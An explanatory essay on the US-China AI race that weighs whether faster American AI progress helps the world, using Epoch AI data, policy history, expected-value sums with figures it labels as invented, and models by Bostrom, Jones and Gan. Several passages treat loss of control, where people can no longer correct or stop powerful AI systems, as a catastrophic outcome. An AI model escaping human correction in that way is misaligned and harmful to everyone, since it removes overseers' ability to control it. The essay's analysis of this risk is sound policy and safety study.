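# The US-China AI race and whether faster American progress is good for the world

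## The claim and the contest it is about

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments now treat that work as a source of national power. Their rivalry is usually called the US-China AI race. Much American policy on chips, electricity and regulation is based on the belief that the world is better off when American developers improve their AI faster, because otherwise China would lead. "The world" here means people everywhere, including in China, so showing that speed serves the American national interest would not be enough to support the claim.

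Officials and executives mostly state the belief without arguing for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and told an event in September that "nothing else would matter" if China were to pull away (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). Senator Jim Banks of Indiana said in March 2026 that if the Chinese win, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us in the process" (Breitbart News, 2026, *Exclusive*). The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*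 (2026), a history openly hostile to the race idea, opens with that advertisement and concludes that many influential people in Washington and Silicon Valley take the race to be "simply fact".

These remarks are all about who is ahead, not how fast American developers should go or what happens to people outside the two countries. A few people have made the case at length, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. But people mostly repeat the short version, which combines claims that need separate evidence.

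### Pace, lead and the good of the world

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Pace is how fast the best American models improve, regardless of anyone else's progress. The lead is how many months Chinese developers take to match the best American model. Neither measures who benefits, so whether faster American progress is good for the world is a separate question.

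American progress can speed up without lengthening the American lead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some test of ability, and American models gain 10 points a year. Chinese developers follow the same path six months behind, so their best model scores 95. Now the Americans double their pace to 20 points a year. The Chinese study each American release and reproduce it six months later, so their pace doubles too. After a year, the best American model scores 120 and the best Chinese model scores 110. The Chinese need another six months to reach 120, so they are still six months behind.

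The capability gap, meaning the difference in measured ability between the best American and best Chinese models on one date, has grown from 5 points to 10. A newspaper could truthfully report a widening gap even though the lead is still six months. Faster progress could even shorten the lead. If both sides had doubled their pace on the same day, the gap would have stayed at 5 points and China would have needed only three months to close it.

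If the American pace stays at 10 points a year and the Chinese pace halves, say because China loses its supply of chips, the American model that scores 100 goes unmatched for twelve months instead of six. Next year's model, at 110, goes unmatched for two years. The American lead grows a great deal, although no American model arrives any sooner.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has measured both the American lead and the pace of progress. It combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI estimates that progress became 90% faster starting in April 2024, and that the best score has climbed by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that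 work through a problem in steps before they answer). The seven-month average doesn't show whether faster progress widened the American lead, because the lag could have shrunk and then grown over the period, or the reverse.

In the real data too, converting a gap in points into a lead in months can give a figure that is far off. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points and four months, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The mismatch probably arises because frontier progress comes in jumps and a few months of data give an unreliable average.

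Governments also use different tools to affect America's pace and its lead. Quicker permits for data centres raise the pace by giving American companies more compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models. Export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protect the lead by slowing China. Guarding against distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, would also protect the lead, since a follower can use distillation to copy some of the leader's progress cheaply.

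A fierce dispute in Washington in late 2026 is about how much access China, the follower in this race, should have to American chips. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026), a bdnews24 report, describes two camps. Business figures close to Trump, including Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, want to sell China high-end American chips so that it has less reason to learn to make its own. China hawks in Congress and in parts of the administration want to cut off access. A person could take either side without having a view on how fast American models should improve.

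Whether AI progress is good for the world can depend on more than its pace or which country leads. If faster progress helps to discover a drug a year sooner, patients gain wherever they can get it, and it hardly matters to them which country was ahead. Faster progress could also end in loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. If that happened first in an American laboratory, the American lead would not help anyone, including Americans.

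Official American wording mixes the two standards, benefit to the world and benefit to Americans. On the White House web page for *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration writes that winning the race will usher in "a new era of human flourishing", but the same sentence ends with "for the American people". The plan also states an aim of "dominance". In *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition of the plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between calling publicly for dominance and wanting allies to build on American technology. He wrote that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies, and he expected the worry to extend to AI. A benefit to Americans therefore can't be treated as a benefit to everyone, though none of this shows that an American lead would be bad for other countries.

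### Who is competing, and with what

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. (Google DeepMind is based in London, and Epoch AI lists it under the United Kingdom in one table, but its owner is American.) The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Zhipu AI. The chief executives of all three have said they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Transformer. AGI is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The Chinese government may have quite different goals from these executives.

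America's great strengths are chips and money. *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, a Wall Street Journal article from November 2025, reported that private investors put $104 billion into American AI start-ups in the first half of that year, which China could not match. Spending has grown since. *The Nvidia whiplash*, a 2026 editorial in The Standard, puts the largest American cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at over $800 billion. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI raised across its funding rounds and stock-market listing with the $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI.

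China has a very large number of capable engineers, lower costs and a state that often moves faster than the American one. It also has an advantage in electricity. The Wall Street Journal reports that Beijing is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the power grid, building computing clusters in places like Inner Mongolia, where wind and solar power are cheap, and planning to link hundreds of data centres into a shared pool by 2028. The White House acknowledges that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid. Chinese manufacturers have also moved ahead in putting AI into physical machines such as robotaxis, autonomous drones and humanoid robots.

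So each country is short of roughly what the other has. Chris McGuire, who helped design the chip controls as a White House official under President Biden, told The Wall Street Journal that the American lead was probably "months but not years" and that the United States was "very lucky" to have its advantage in chips. McGuire has an obvious stake in the importance of chips, but his estimate of the lead is consistent with Epoch AI's seven months.

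### What winning would mean

A race, in the strict sense, is a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will reach the goal first. The United States and China both have this fear. The Wall Street Journal describes Washington as worried that "authoritarian AI" will erode American supremacy, and Beijing as convinced that falling behind would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's rise. It is much less clear what goal they are racing toward.

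In *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Sam Roggeveen doubts that the word "race" fits. It suggests a finish line, with a winner who gains a decisive edge over the loser. Roggeveen quotes at length from Dan Wang, who recently wrote a book comparing China and the United States. Wang says that Silicon Valley's talk of a race made more sense to him once he learned the term "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a superiority large enough to let one actor dominate all others.

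Wang describes two ways that AI might give a country such an advantage. A superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, might find ways to cripple an adversary's military command systems. The advantage might also come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If each generation builds the next one faster, then past some threshold the leading country could pull far ahead within weeks, and a seven-month lead would be enormous.

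Wang doesn't believe that reaching superintelligence first would give the United States a lasting advantage. He argues that Chinese developers are close behind, so unless the advantage is decisive immediately, they will have superintelligence soon after the Americans do, just as the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. Roggeveen partly agrees, but he thinks the bomb also shows that being first can matter. The Second World War would have gone very differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built it first, though it is less obvious that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. He therefore thinks that whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a weapon that eclipses nuclear arms, and on whether the two countries are in a struggle for survival or a long contest for advantage.

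Whether AI could give the leader a decisive advantage matters for the claim because it determines how much a lead of a few months matters. If so, even a small lead could decide the contest, and whether that was good or bad would depend on who held the lead and what they did with it. Otherwise, a lead matters only for what the leader does before the others catch up.

Some people in the Trump administration have defined winning differently. David Sacks, then its senior AI adviser, said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", as quoted in Transformer. That is closer to market share than to capability, and a country could do well by that measure with models slightly behind the best. Caleb Withers of CNAS noted in 2025 that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in both capability and usage, even though the strongest closed models were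 American.

### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 summits

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the US was not prepared. According to Transformer, the commissioners asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

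The administration tightened those controls in late 2023, and what followed looks a lot like a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which then responds in kind. Beijing had at first reacted cautiously to ChatGPT. For a time, companies seeking approval for a model had to write as many as 70,000 questions to test whether its answers were safe. After the tightening, The Wall Street Journal reports, officials became convinced that developers needed more help. They loosened rules, offered cheap computing power and pressed companies to move faster. One leading company took calls from ten government agencies in a single month. The chip controls were only part of the cause, since American models were also improving quickly and Chinese executives were lobbying for lighter rules.

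In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that nearly matched OpenAI's best at a fraction of the cost. Most of DeepSeek's money came from its founder's hedge fund, and it had little help from the state. R1 came out on Trump's first day in office, the day he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Sacks took the model as proof that Trump had been right to revoke it. A month later Xi Jinping called in DeepSeek's founder and other technology executives and told them to concentrate on AI, according to Wall Street Journal sources familiar with the meeting.

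The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The opening line describes the United States as being in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan's reasoning is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Trump said of the race that month that America "is going to win it". He had already dropped Biden's framework for controlling access to compute worldwide, and in December 2025 he allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China.

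Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the Washington meeting they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House said that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). (In official American use the phrase now covers AI in general, a much broader sense than Bostrom's.) Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The agreed measures do not include pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed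 of frontier development, alone or by agreement.

In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the Trump administration had restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that it is still unclear how the incident channel will work. As of late November, a fourth meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Congress was to take up a defence bill with further limits on chip exports that same month.

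## What the claim has to show, premise by premise

Someone who says that the world gains when American developers go faster is making several claims at once. The whole argument needs seven premises:

1. The policies that its supporters favour, such as quicker permits for data centres and lighter regulation, really do speed up American AI.
2. The extra speed widens the American lead, or at least stops it from shrinking.
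3. China would not slow down if the United States did.
4. Being ahead in AI gives a country power that matters.
5. An American lead serves the world better than parity or a Chinese lead would.
6. The gain to the world is bigger than the added risk and disruption.
7. No other policy gets the same gain more cheaply.

Politicians tend to assert one or two of these premises and leave the rest unstated. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if the United States pauses to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He assumes that the People's Republic of China would not pause too. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.) *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026),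 by two law professors who think the race is a mistake, quotes both remarks.

People who write about the race at length often leave premises unstated too. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz splits the case for racing to a decisive strategic advantage into four theses and complains that people usually discuss only the last and silently assume the other three.

### What the argument can do without

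The simplest case for speed is that benefits such as new drugs reach people sooner, whichever country is ahead. This argument requires that the policies work, that the gain outweighs the added risk, and that there is no better way to get it. It can hold even if premises 2 to 5 are all false. Its weakness is that the gain lasts only until the benefits would have arrived anyway, so it may not outweigh much risk.

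Most officials argue instead that faster progress helps the United States stay ahead of China. That argument depends on more premises, which must all be true. The extra speed has to affect who is ahead, being ahead has to confer power, and the world has to be better off if the United States holds that power.

Some of the premises can hold in a weaker form. America's lead doesn't have to grow, as long as it would have shrunk if American developers had gone slower. The main threat to this premise is that China's pace might simply follow America's. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors.

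The power doesn't have to be decisive either. Arbel and Tokson deny that AI competition has a finish line, yet they accept that American superiority can be beneficial "on the margin". But they don't think a marginal benefit justifies dropping the cost-benefit analysis that regulators apply to every other technology. So a person can consistently want an American lead and oppose going faster to get it.

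Someone could also prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but prefer parity to both, perhaps because two equal powers would restrain each other. They would want the United States to speed up if it were behind, but not to pull further ahead.

China's reaction to an American slowdown matters mostly to people who think AI is dangerous. If there were no serious risk, neither country would have much reason to slow down, whatever the other did. But if the risk is real and China would slow down too, both countries could have more time for safety research while the American lead stayed the same. Racing would then sacrifice that time to protect a lead that a joint slowdown could also preserve. *Against Racing to AGI* argues roughly this, claiming that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, promises most of the supposed benefits of racing at much smaller risk.

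Even if China does not cooperate, supporters of faster American progress have to explain why the United States should seek a lead through speed rather than through other policies, such as export controls.

### Putting the premises into a sum

A simple formula shows how the premises fit together:

W = (1 − r)(pA + (1 − p)C) + b

W is the expected value of the outcome to people everywhere. A catastrophe, such as loss of control, has probability r and value 0. If there is no catastrophe, the United States comes first with probability p, and the world is then worth A. Otherwise China comes first, and the world is worth C. The last term, b, is the value of benefits that arrive earlier.

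If speed has no effect on who leads, the probability of an American lead stays the same. If being ahead gives no power that matters, the outcome is equally good whichever country leads, so changing that probability makes no difference. If an American lead is worse for the world than a Chinese one, raising the probability does harm. Speed is worth its risks when the expected outcome for the world is better on the faster path, and checking whether a less risky policy would do better requires estimating the expected outcome under that policy too.

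The figures in this example are all invented. A is 100 and b is 0. On the slower path, the United States has an 80% chance of coming first, and the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Speed raises the chance of coming first to 88% and the chance of catastrophe to 8%.

Suppose a Chinese lead would give a worse but tolerable world, worth 70. On the slower path, the world is worth 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 70 = 94 if it avoids catastrophe, and the 5% risk of catastrophe cuts that to 89.3. On the faster path, it is worth 96.4 if it avoids catastrophe, but the 8% risk cuts that to 88.7, which is slightly worse than on the slower path.

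Suppose a Chinese lead would be grim, worth only 20. The same change in speed raises W from 79.8 to 83.2. But if speed brings the extra risk and China keeps up anyway, so p stays at 0.80, W falls to 77.3.

| Invented case | W, slower path | W, faster path | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 70, speed raises p to 0.88 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 7.4% |
| C = 20, speed raises p to 0.88 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 11.7% |
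| C = 20, p stays at 0.80 | 79.8 | 77.3 | 5.0% |

The last column gives the chance of catastrophe at which speed stops being worthwhile. Speed can add up to 2.4 percentage points of risk before that happens if a Chinese lead is worth 70, and up to 6.7 points if it is worth 20. With the original 8% risk, and p rising to 0.88, speed stops being worthwhile once C rises above about 62. Two people could therefore agree about chips, safety and China's progress and still disagree about speed, because one expects a Chinese lead to be terrible and the other only disappointing. Someone who dreads a Chinese lead also has the most reason to check that speed affects who leads. The largest loss in the table comes from wrongly assuming that it does.

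Earlier benefits can also change the answer. In the first case, a b of a little over 0.6 would make speed worthwhile, and in the last case b would have to be about 2.5. The formula adds b whatever happens, which is right for benefits that people enjoy before any catastrophe. Benefits that arrive later should shrink with the chance of survival, as A and C do.

The sum leaves out parity and war. Arbel and Tokson point out that a country that expects its rival to gain a superweapon might strike first. A war could kill huge numbers of people without any loss of control, and faster progress might make war more or less likely. Setting the value of catastrophe at 0 is also a simplification. Many catastrophes would leave survivors who recover, and a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction, which would make C negative.

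The formula also treats r as a single number that doesn't depend on who leads. A developer with a comfortable lead could use some of it for testing, in which case a higher p would lower r. More investment also doesn't necessarily raise the risk. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner but can raise or lower the risk.

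Finally, the formula treats China's choices as fixed, but the two countries' choices affect each other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, describes a game with similar ingredients (payoffs for winning, losing and doom, and a chance of losing control) in which each side decides whether to build. Once the chance of losing control is high enough, neither side gains by breaking a joint pause. But the payoffs measure what each side wants for itself, so the game shows what the two countries might do, not which outcome is best for everyone.

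### Sooner or safer

Philosophers and economists have studied the tradeoff between earlier benefits and higher risk for years, mostly in models without a rival country. They get very different answers, and much of the difference comes from whether they count people who don't exist yet.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) argues that someone who wants as much well-being as possible, whoever has it, should almost ignore speed and work on safety. It imagines a civilisation that settles the surrounding group of galaxies. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, every second of delay loses the chance of over ten trillion human lives. But such a civilisation could last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or decades loses a minute fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, which is roughly why Bostrom concludes that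 cutting the risk of extinction, or of some similarly permanent failure, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

The same paper gives a different answer for people who care only about those who are already alive or will exist anyway. They have to weigh the risk of extinction against the certainty that people will die of old age during any delay. Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes up that version of the question. About 170,000 people die every day, so forgoing superintelligence is dangerous too. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

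In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Gambling on 1,400 years gives a higher life expectancy than a certain 40 as long as the chance of dying in the gamble is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give 33%.

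The 97% applies to a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, which isn't the choice in a debate about pace. Bostrom's next model allows waiting. The risk falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying. His formula implies a level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that level is about 19%, so a world that starts at 20% should wait only eight months. If research halves the risk every year, the level is about 3.4%, which takes two and a half years to reach from 20%. If research cuts the risk by just 1% a year, a world that starts at 20% shouldn't wait at all, because the delay would barely reduce the risk.

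These delays are probably too short, even by the paper's own standard. The model uses a 2.5% annual chance of death for everyone, to match an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 1% of the world's population, because most people now alive will die decades from now. With that lower death rate in the formula, the 19% drops to about 6%. Existing people would still want superintelligence eventually, but the best delay for them would grow from eight months to around a decade.

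Bostrom also considers how the pace of safety research might change over time. He expects a burst of progress once researchers can study a system capable of AGI, followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, it is best to move quickly until that system exists, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work to less scrupulous developers, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct stance.

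Economists have also asked how much risk of extinction higher incomes are worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of ending humanity, a figure he admits is made up. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, people in this model should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption, and the multiple rises as people get richer.

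If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the multiple rises slowly. People should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if extra consumption loses its value fast enough to put a ceiling on how much money can improve a life, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is five, already below six, so they shouldn't use the AI at all.

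Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction more than higher consumption does. In a second model, Jones assumes that AI poses a one-time extinction risk at the start. If the value of consumption has a ceiling, people should accept a risk of about 5% in return for 10% growth, or 29% if AI also halves the ordinary death rate. Someone who is already rich gains little from more consumption, but extra years of life trade off directly against the years that extinction would take away.

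Jones and Bostrom both expect poorer people to be more willing to take the gamble. Jones expects this because extra consumption does more for them. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. This matters when the standard is the welfare of people everywhere, since most of the world is much poorer than the United States. But it supports faster American progress only if the benefits reach poorer people.

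Giving more weight to future generations has a less obvious effect in Jones's work than in *Astronomical Waste*. If AI brings unlimited consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk in one of his examples from 7% to 3%, as one would expect. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives too. With the same number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan permanently doubles the population, and a planner who wants the largest total well-being would take a 50% risk of extinction to get that.

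This is compatible with Bostrom's ten million years because the two models involve different choices. In Jones's model, people who decline the gamble go without longer lives for good, while in Bostrom's they can have the same future a little later. Debates about pace are nearly always about Bostrom's kind of choice, since a slower American industry would still develop AI. Jones also notes that it may be best to delay using AI until the risk comes down. So if the benefits are still available later, counting future generations is a strong reason to put safety ahead of speed.

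Counting future generations makes b tiny compared with A and C, but it doesn't settle how far apart A and C are. If a Chinese lead would last a few years and leave no lasting mark, C might be 99 on the same invented scale, and adding a tenth of a percentage point of risk would be enough to make speed do more harm than good. If, instead, whoever leads first could permanently shape the world's institutions, the difference between A and C would also last for all those generations, and a rise in p could justify a real risk. People who care mainly about the distant future can therefore support racing if they believe that the winner's power would last and that Chinese power would be much worse than American power. People who care mainly about those now alive have a simpler reason to want speed, because b is large for them.

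All of this assumes that a delay would make AI safer, which depends on how much protection safety research produces. Gan (2026) models this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the model, a regulator wants to keep the chance of an irreversible loss of control to about 1% a month and delay development by no more than 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up with a leader who had stopped. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the longest allowed delay gives researchers 30 months in all. Without protection, the most advanced model would be 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's limit allows. Safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, and each halving takes about three months even with all of the company's computing power. They would therefore need at least 17 of the 30 months. If their research is less than 57% as productive as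 Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

Putting all computing power into safety research first, then following the original development path, can work in the model. Because computing power keeps growing, a company that starts a year late can keep to the original timetable with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it puts the rest into more safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, against 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything from the first two years. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the two risk figures illustrate what a year could be worth and are not estimates. As Gan says, nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

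A government could also spend money on reducing AI risk without asking American developers to slow down or waiting for China to agree to anything. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on this can be justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if future generations count for nothing.

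## The case for speeding up American AI

Bostrom and Jones both weigh speed against safety. The strongest advocates of faster American AI progress mostly reject that tradeoff. They think the danger is small, or that more progress is the best remedy for it, so they see delay as almost entirely harmful.

The White House made the official case for speeding up American AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Axios (2025) read as permission for industry to move as fast as it wants. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, had already made the best-known popular case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he called developing and spreading AI "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves" (Andreessen, 2023). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a more detailed case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. Both men stand to make money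 if governments agree with them, which is a good reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them.

### Earlier gains, and who keeps them

Andreessen argues that smarter people do better in almost every part of life, and that intelligence produced the medicine, energy and machinery that, by his reckoning, raised living standards 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. AI can add to everyone's intelligence, so it should bring more of the same. Scientists would find more drugs, workers would produce more, and wages would rise while prices fell. If AI will bring these benefits, people are better off getting them sooner. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, started their research organisation, Biohub, to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects AI to make that possible "much sooner".

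The argument also depends on the gains reaching people outside America, which Andreessen expects to happen because of greed. He argues that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, which is why Elon Musk used the profits from an expensive Tesla to build cheaper ones. Companies that have to compete cut their prices until everyone can afford the product, and customers end up with most of the value. Andreessen supports this last claim with a link to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by the Yale economist William Nordhaus.

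*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) estimated Schumpeterian profits, the extra profits that firms earn by keeping part of the return on their own innovations, for American business outside farming. Rising productivity would mainly raise profits if innovators kept most of the gains, and mainly lower prices if customers got them. Nordhaus concluded that innovators capture only a tiny fraction of the benefit to society. In the 2004 version of the work, which covers 1948 to 2001, he put their share at about 2.2%.

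That figure is so low because innovators keep little at first and soon lose most of it. On Nordhaus's estimates, they start with about 7% of the gain, and competition then wears away about a fifth of the extra profit each year. Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year for good. The inventor gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third, and never collects more than $35 in total, while the $100 saving continues every year. (The share doesn't fall to zero because the calculation gives early years more weight than later ones.)

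The 2.2% is an average for a whole economy over half a century, and AI companies could keep much more. A company whose model nobody can match for a year has more power over prices than most firms did in Nordhaus's data. But Zuckerberg says that rivals in the industry copy innovations "within months", which would limit that power. Nordhaus also studied only the American economy, so his estimate doesn't show how much of the gain reaches poorer countries.

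He also measured benefits but not harms. A company that captures 2% of the benefit it creates may also bear only a small part of the damage if its product goes badly wrong. So his finding is a reason to think companies invest too little in preventing disasters, as well as in useful research.

It also gives the world little reason to care which country innovates, if users keep nearly all the gain either way. Yet Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen ends his essay by calling for the "absolute global dominance" of American and Western AI, adding "We win, they lose". His reason is political. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes him as calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", because he thinks China sees AI as a tool of authoritarian control and intends to spread that use around the world. Someone could accept his arguments about prices and customers and still doubt this claim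 about China.

### Faster research or faster adoption

Speeding up AI can mean building better models sooner or getting hospitals, schools and companies to make more use of the models already available, and Andreessen wants both.

The White House's Action Plan says the bottleneck is "the limited and slow adoption of AI", particularly in large, established organisations, and not necessarily the supply of models or tools. It describes healthcare as especially slow, and blames distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Its proposed remedies include national standards for particular industries and "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test AI tools quickly under a regulator's supervision. These remedies don't require a better frontier model, and if the White House is right about the bottleneck, a better model would do little for a hospital that doesn't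 use the current ones.

Drug development has a similar problem. Suppose a drug takes four years to find and eight to test (invented figures). AI that halves the time to find it would bring the drug to patients two years sooner. Cutting the testing time by a quarter would also save two years, and might not require AI. Zuckerberg accepts this point, since he wants the Food and Drug Administration to streamline its tests and approvals to keep up with AI-driven discovery.

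The two kinds of speed also have different risks. More capable models could lead to loss of control or give new help to people who want to build weapons. Wider use of current models brings errors, lost jobs and dependence on a few suppliers. Those harms can be serious, but people can usually notice them and change course. A government could therefore push hard for adoption without rushing the development of more capable models. The two aren't fully separate, because revenue from adoption pays for more research, and a model can do more damage once it is connected to a company's systems.

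Some benefits require better models. Wider use of today's AI cannot cure every disease, for example. But the promise of earlier benefits supports faster adoption more directly than it supports faster frontier research, and most of the catastrophic risk comes from that research.

### Spreading American technology

At the plan's launch, Sacks said the United States must win the AI race to "remain the leading economic and military power", according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). His test of winning is whether the world runs on the American technology stack, which includes everything from chips to models and applications.

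Supporters of faster American progress argue that foreign companies and governments will need AI, and that those who buy an American stack will write their software for it and train their staff to use it. Switching to a Chinese stack later would mean redoing much of that work, so most of them stay. Other suppliers then design products to fit what customers already have, and American technology becomes the standard. Revenue from sales also helps fund further research. If American companies fail to meet the demand, Chinese companies can gain the same advantages, which is why the White House says such a failure would be "an unforced error".

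Under the plan, the Commerce Department would therefore collect proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" export packages. Other agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, would help close deals with countries that join "America's AI alliance". The White House also wants leading American open-weight models because it thinks they could become global standards in parts of business and research. Zuckerberg agrees that the best way to secure American leadership is "to distribute our systems widely". On the day he published his essay, Meta said it was releasing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

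Wide distribution is more likely to set a lasting standard when a product has network effects, meaning it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. People bought computers that ran Windows because so many programs worked on them, and programmers wrote for Windows because so many people had it. A slightly better rival can't easily break into a market like that.

AI chips benefit from a similar effect. Programmers have spent years writing tools for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and those tools make the chips more useful to the next programmer. The effect is much weaker for models. A chatbot doesn't answer a doctor's questions noticeably better when the hospital next door uses it too, and a company can often switch models with modest changes to its software.

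Zuckerberg's account of the market suggests that models don't lock people in. He writes that people "always want to use the most advanced models", or the most advanced at a given cost, and concludes that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". But if customers always move to the best model, the leader loses them as soon as someone overtakes it. A two-month advantage can then be worth a lot of money to Meta without having a lasting effect on the world's standards.

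Lock-in could grow as AI products change. Zuckerberg wants everyone to have a personal agent that knows their goals, health, finances and relationships. People would find it hard to leave such an agent, even if nobody else used it, because they would have to start again with a new one. Economists call this a switching cost. If agents from different companies also have to interact, the company with the most users might be able to set the rules for how they do so. In that case it would matter which company signed up customers first.

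Even then, the best model wouldn't necessarily win the most customers, because price, permission to modify the model, and local support matter too. Open-weight models also give the country that made them less power than the word "standard" suggests. A foreign company that has downloaded a model can run it on its own computers, and neither Meta nor the US government can switch it off.

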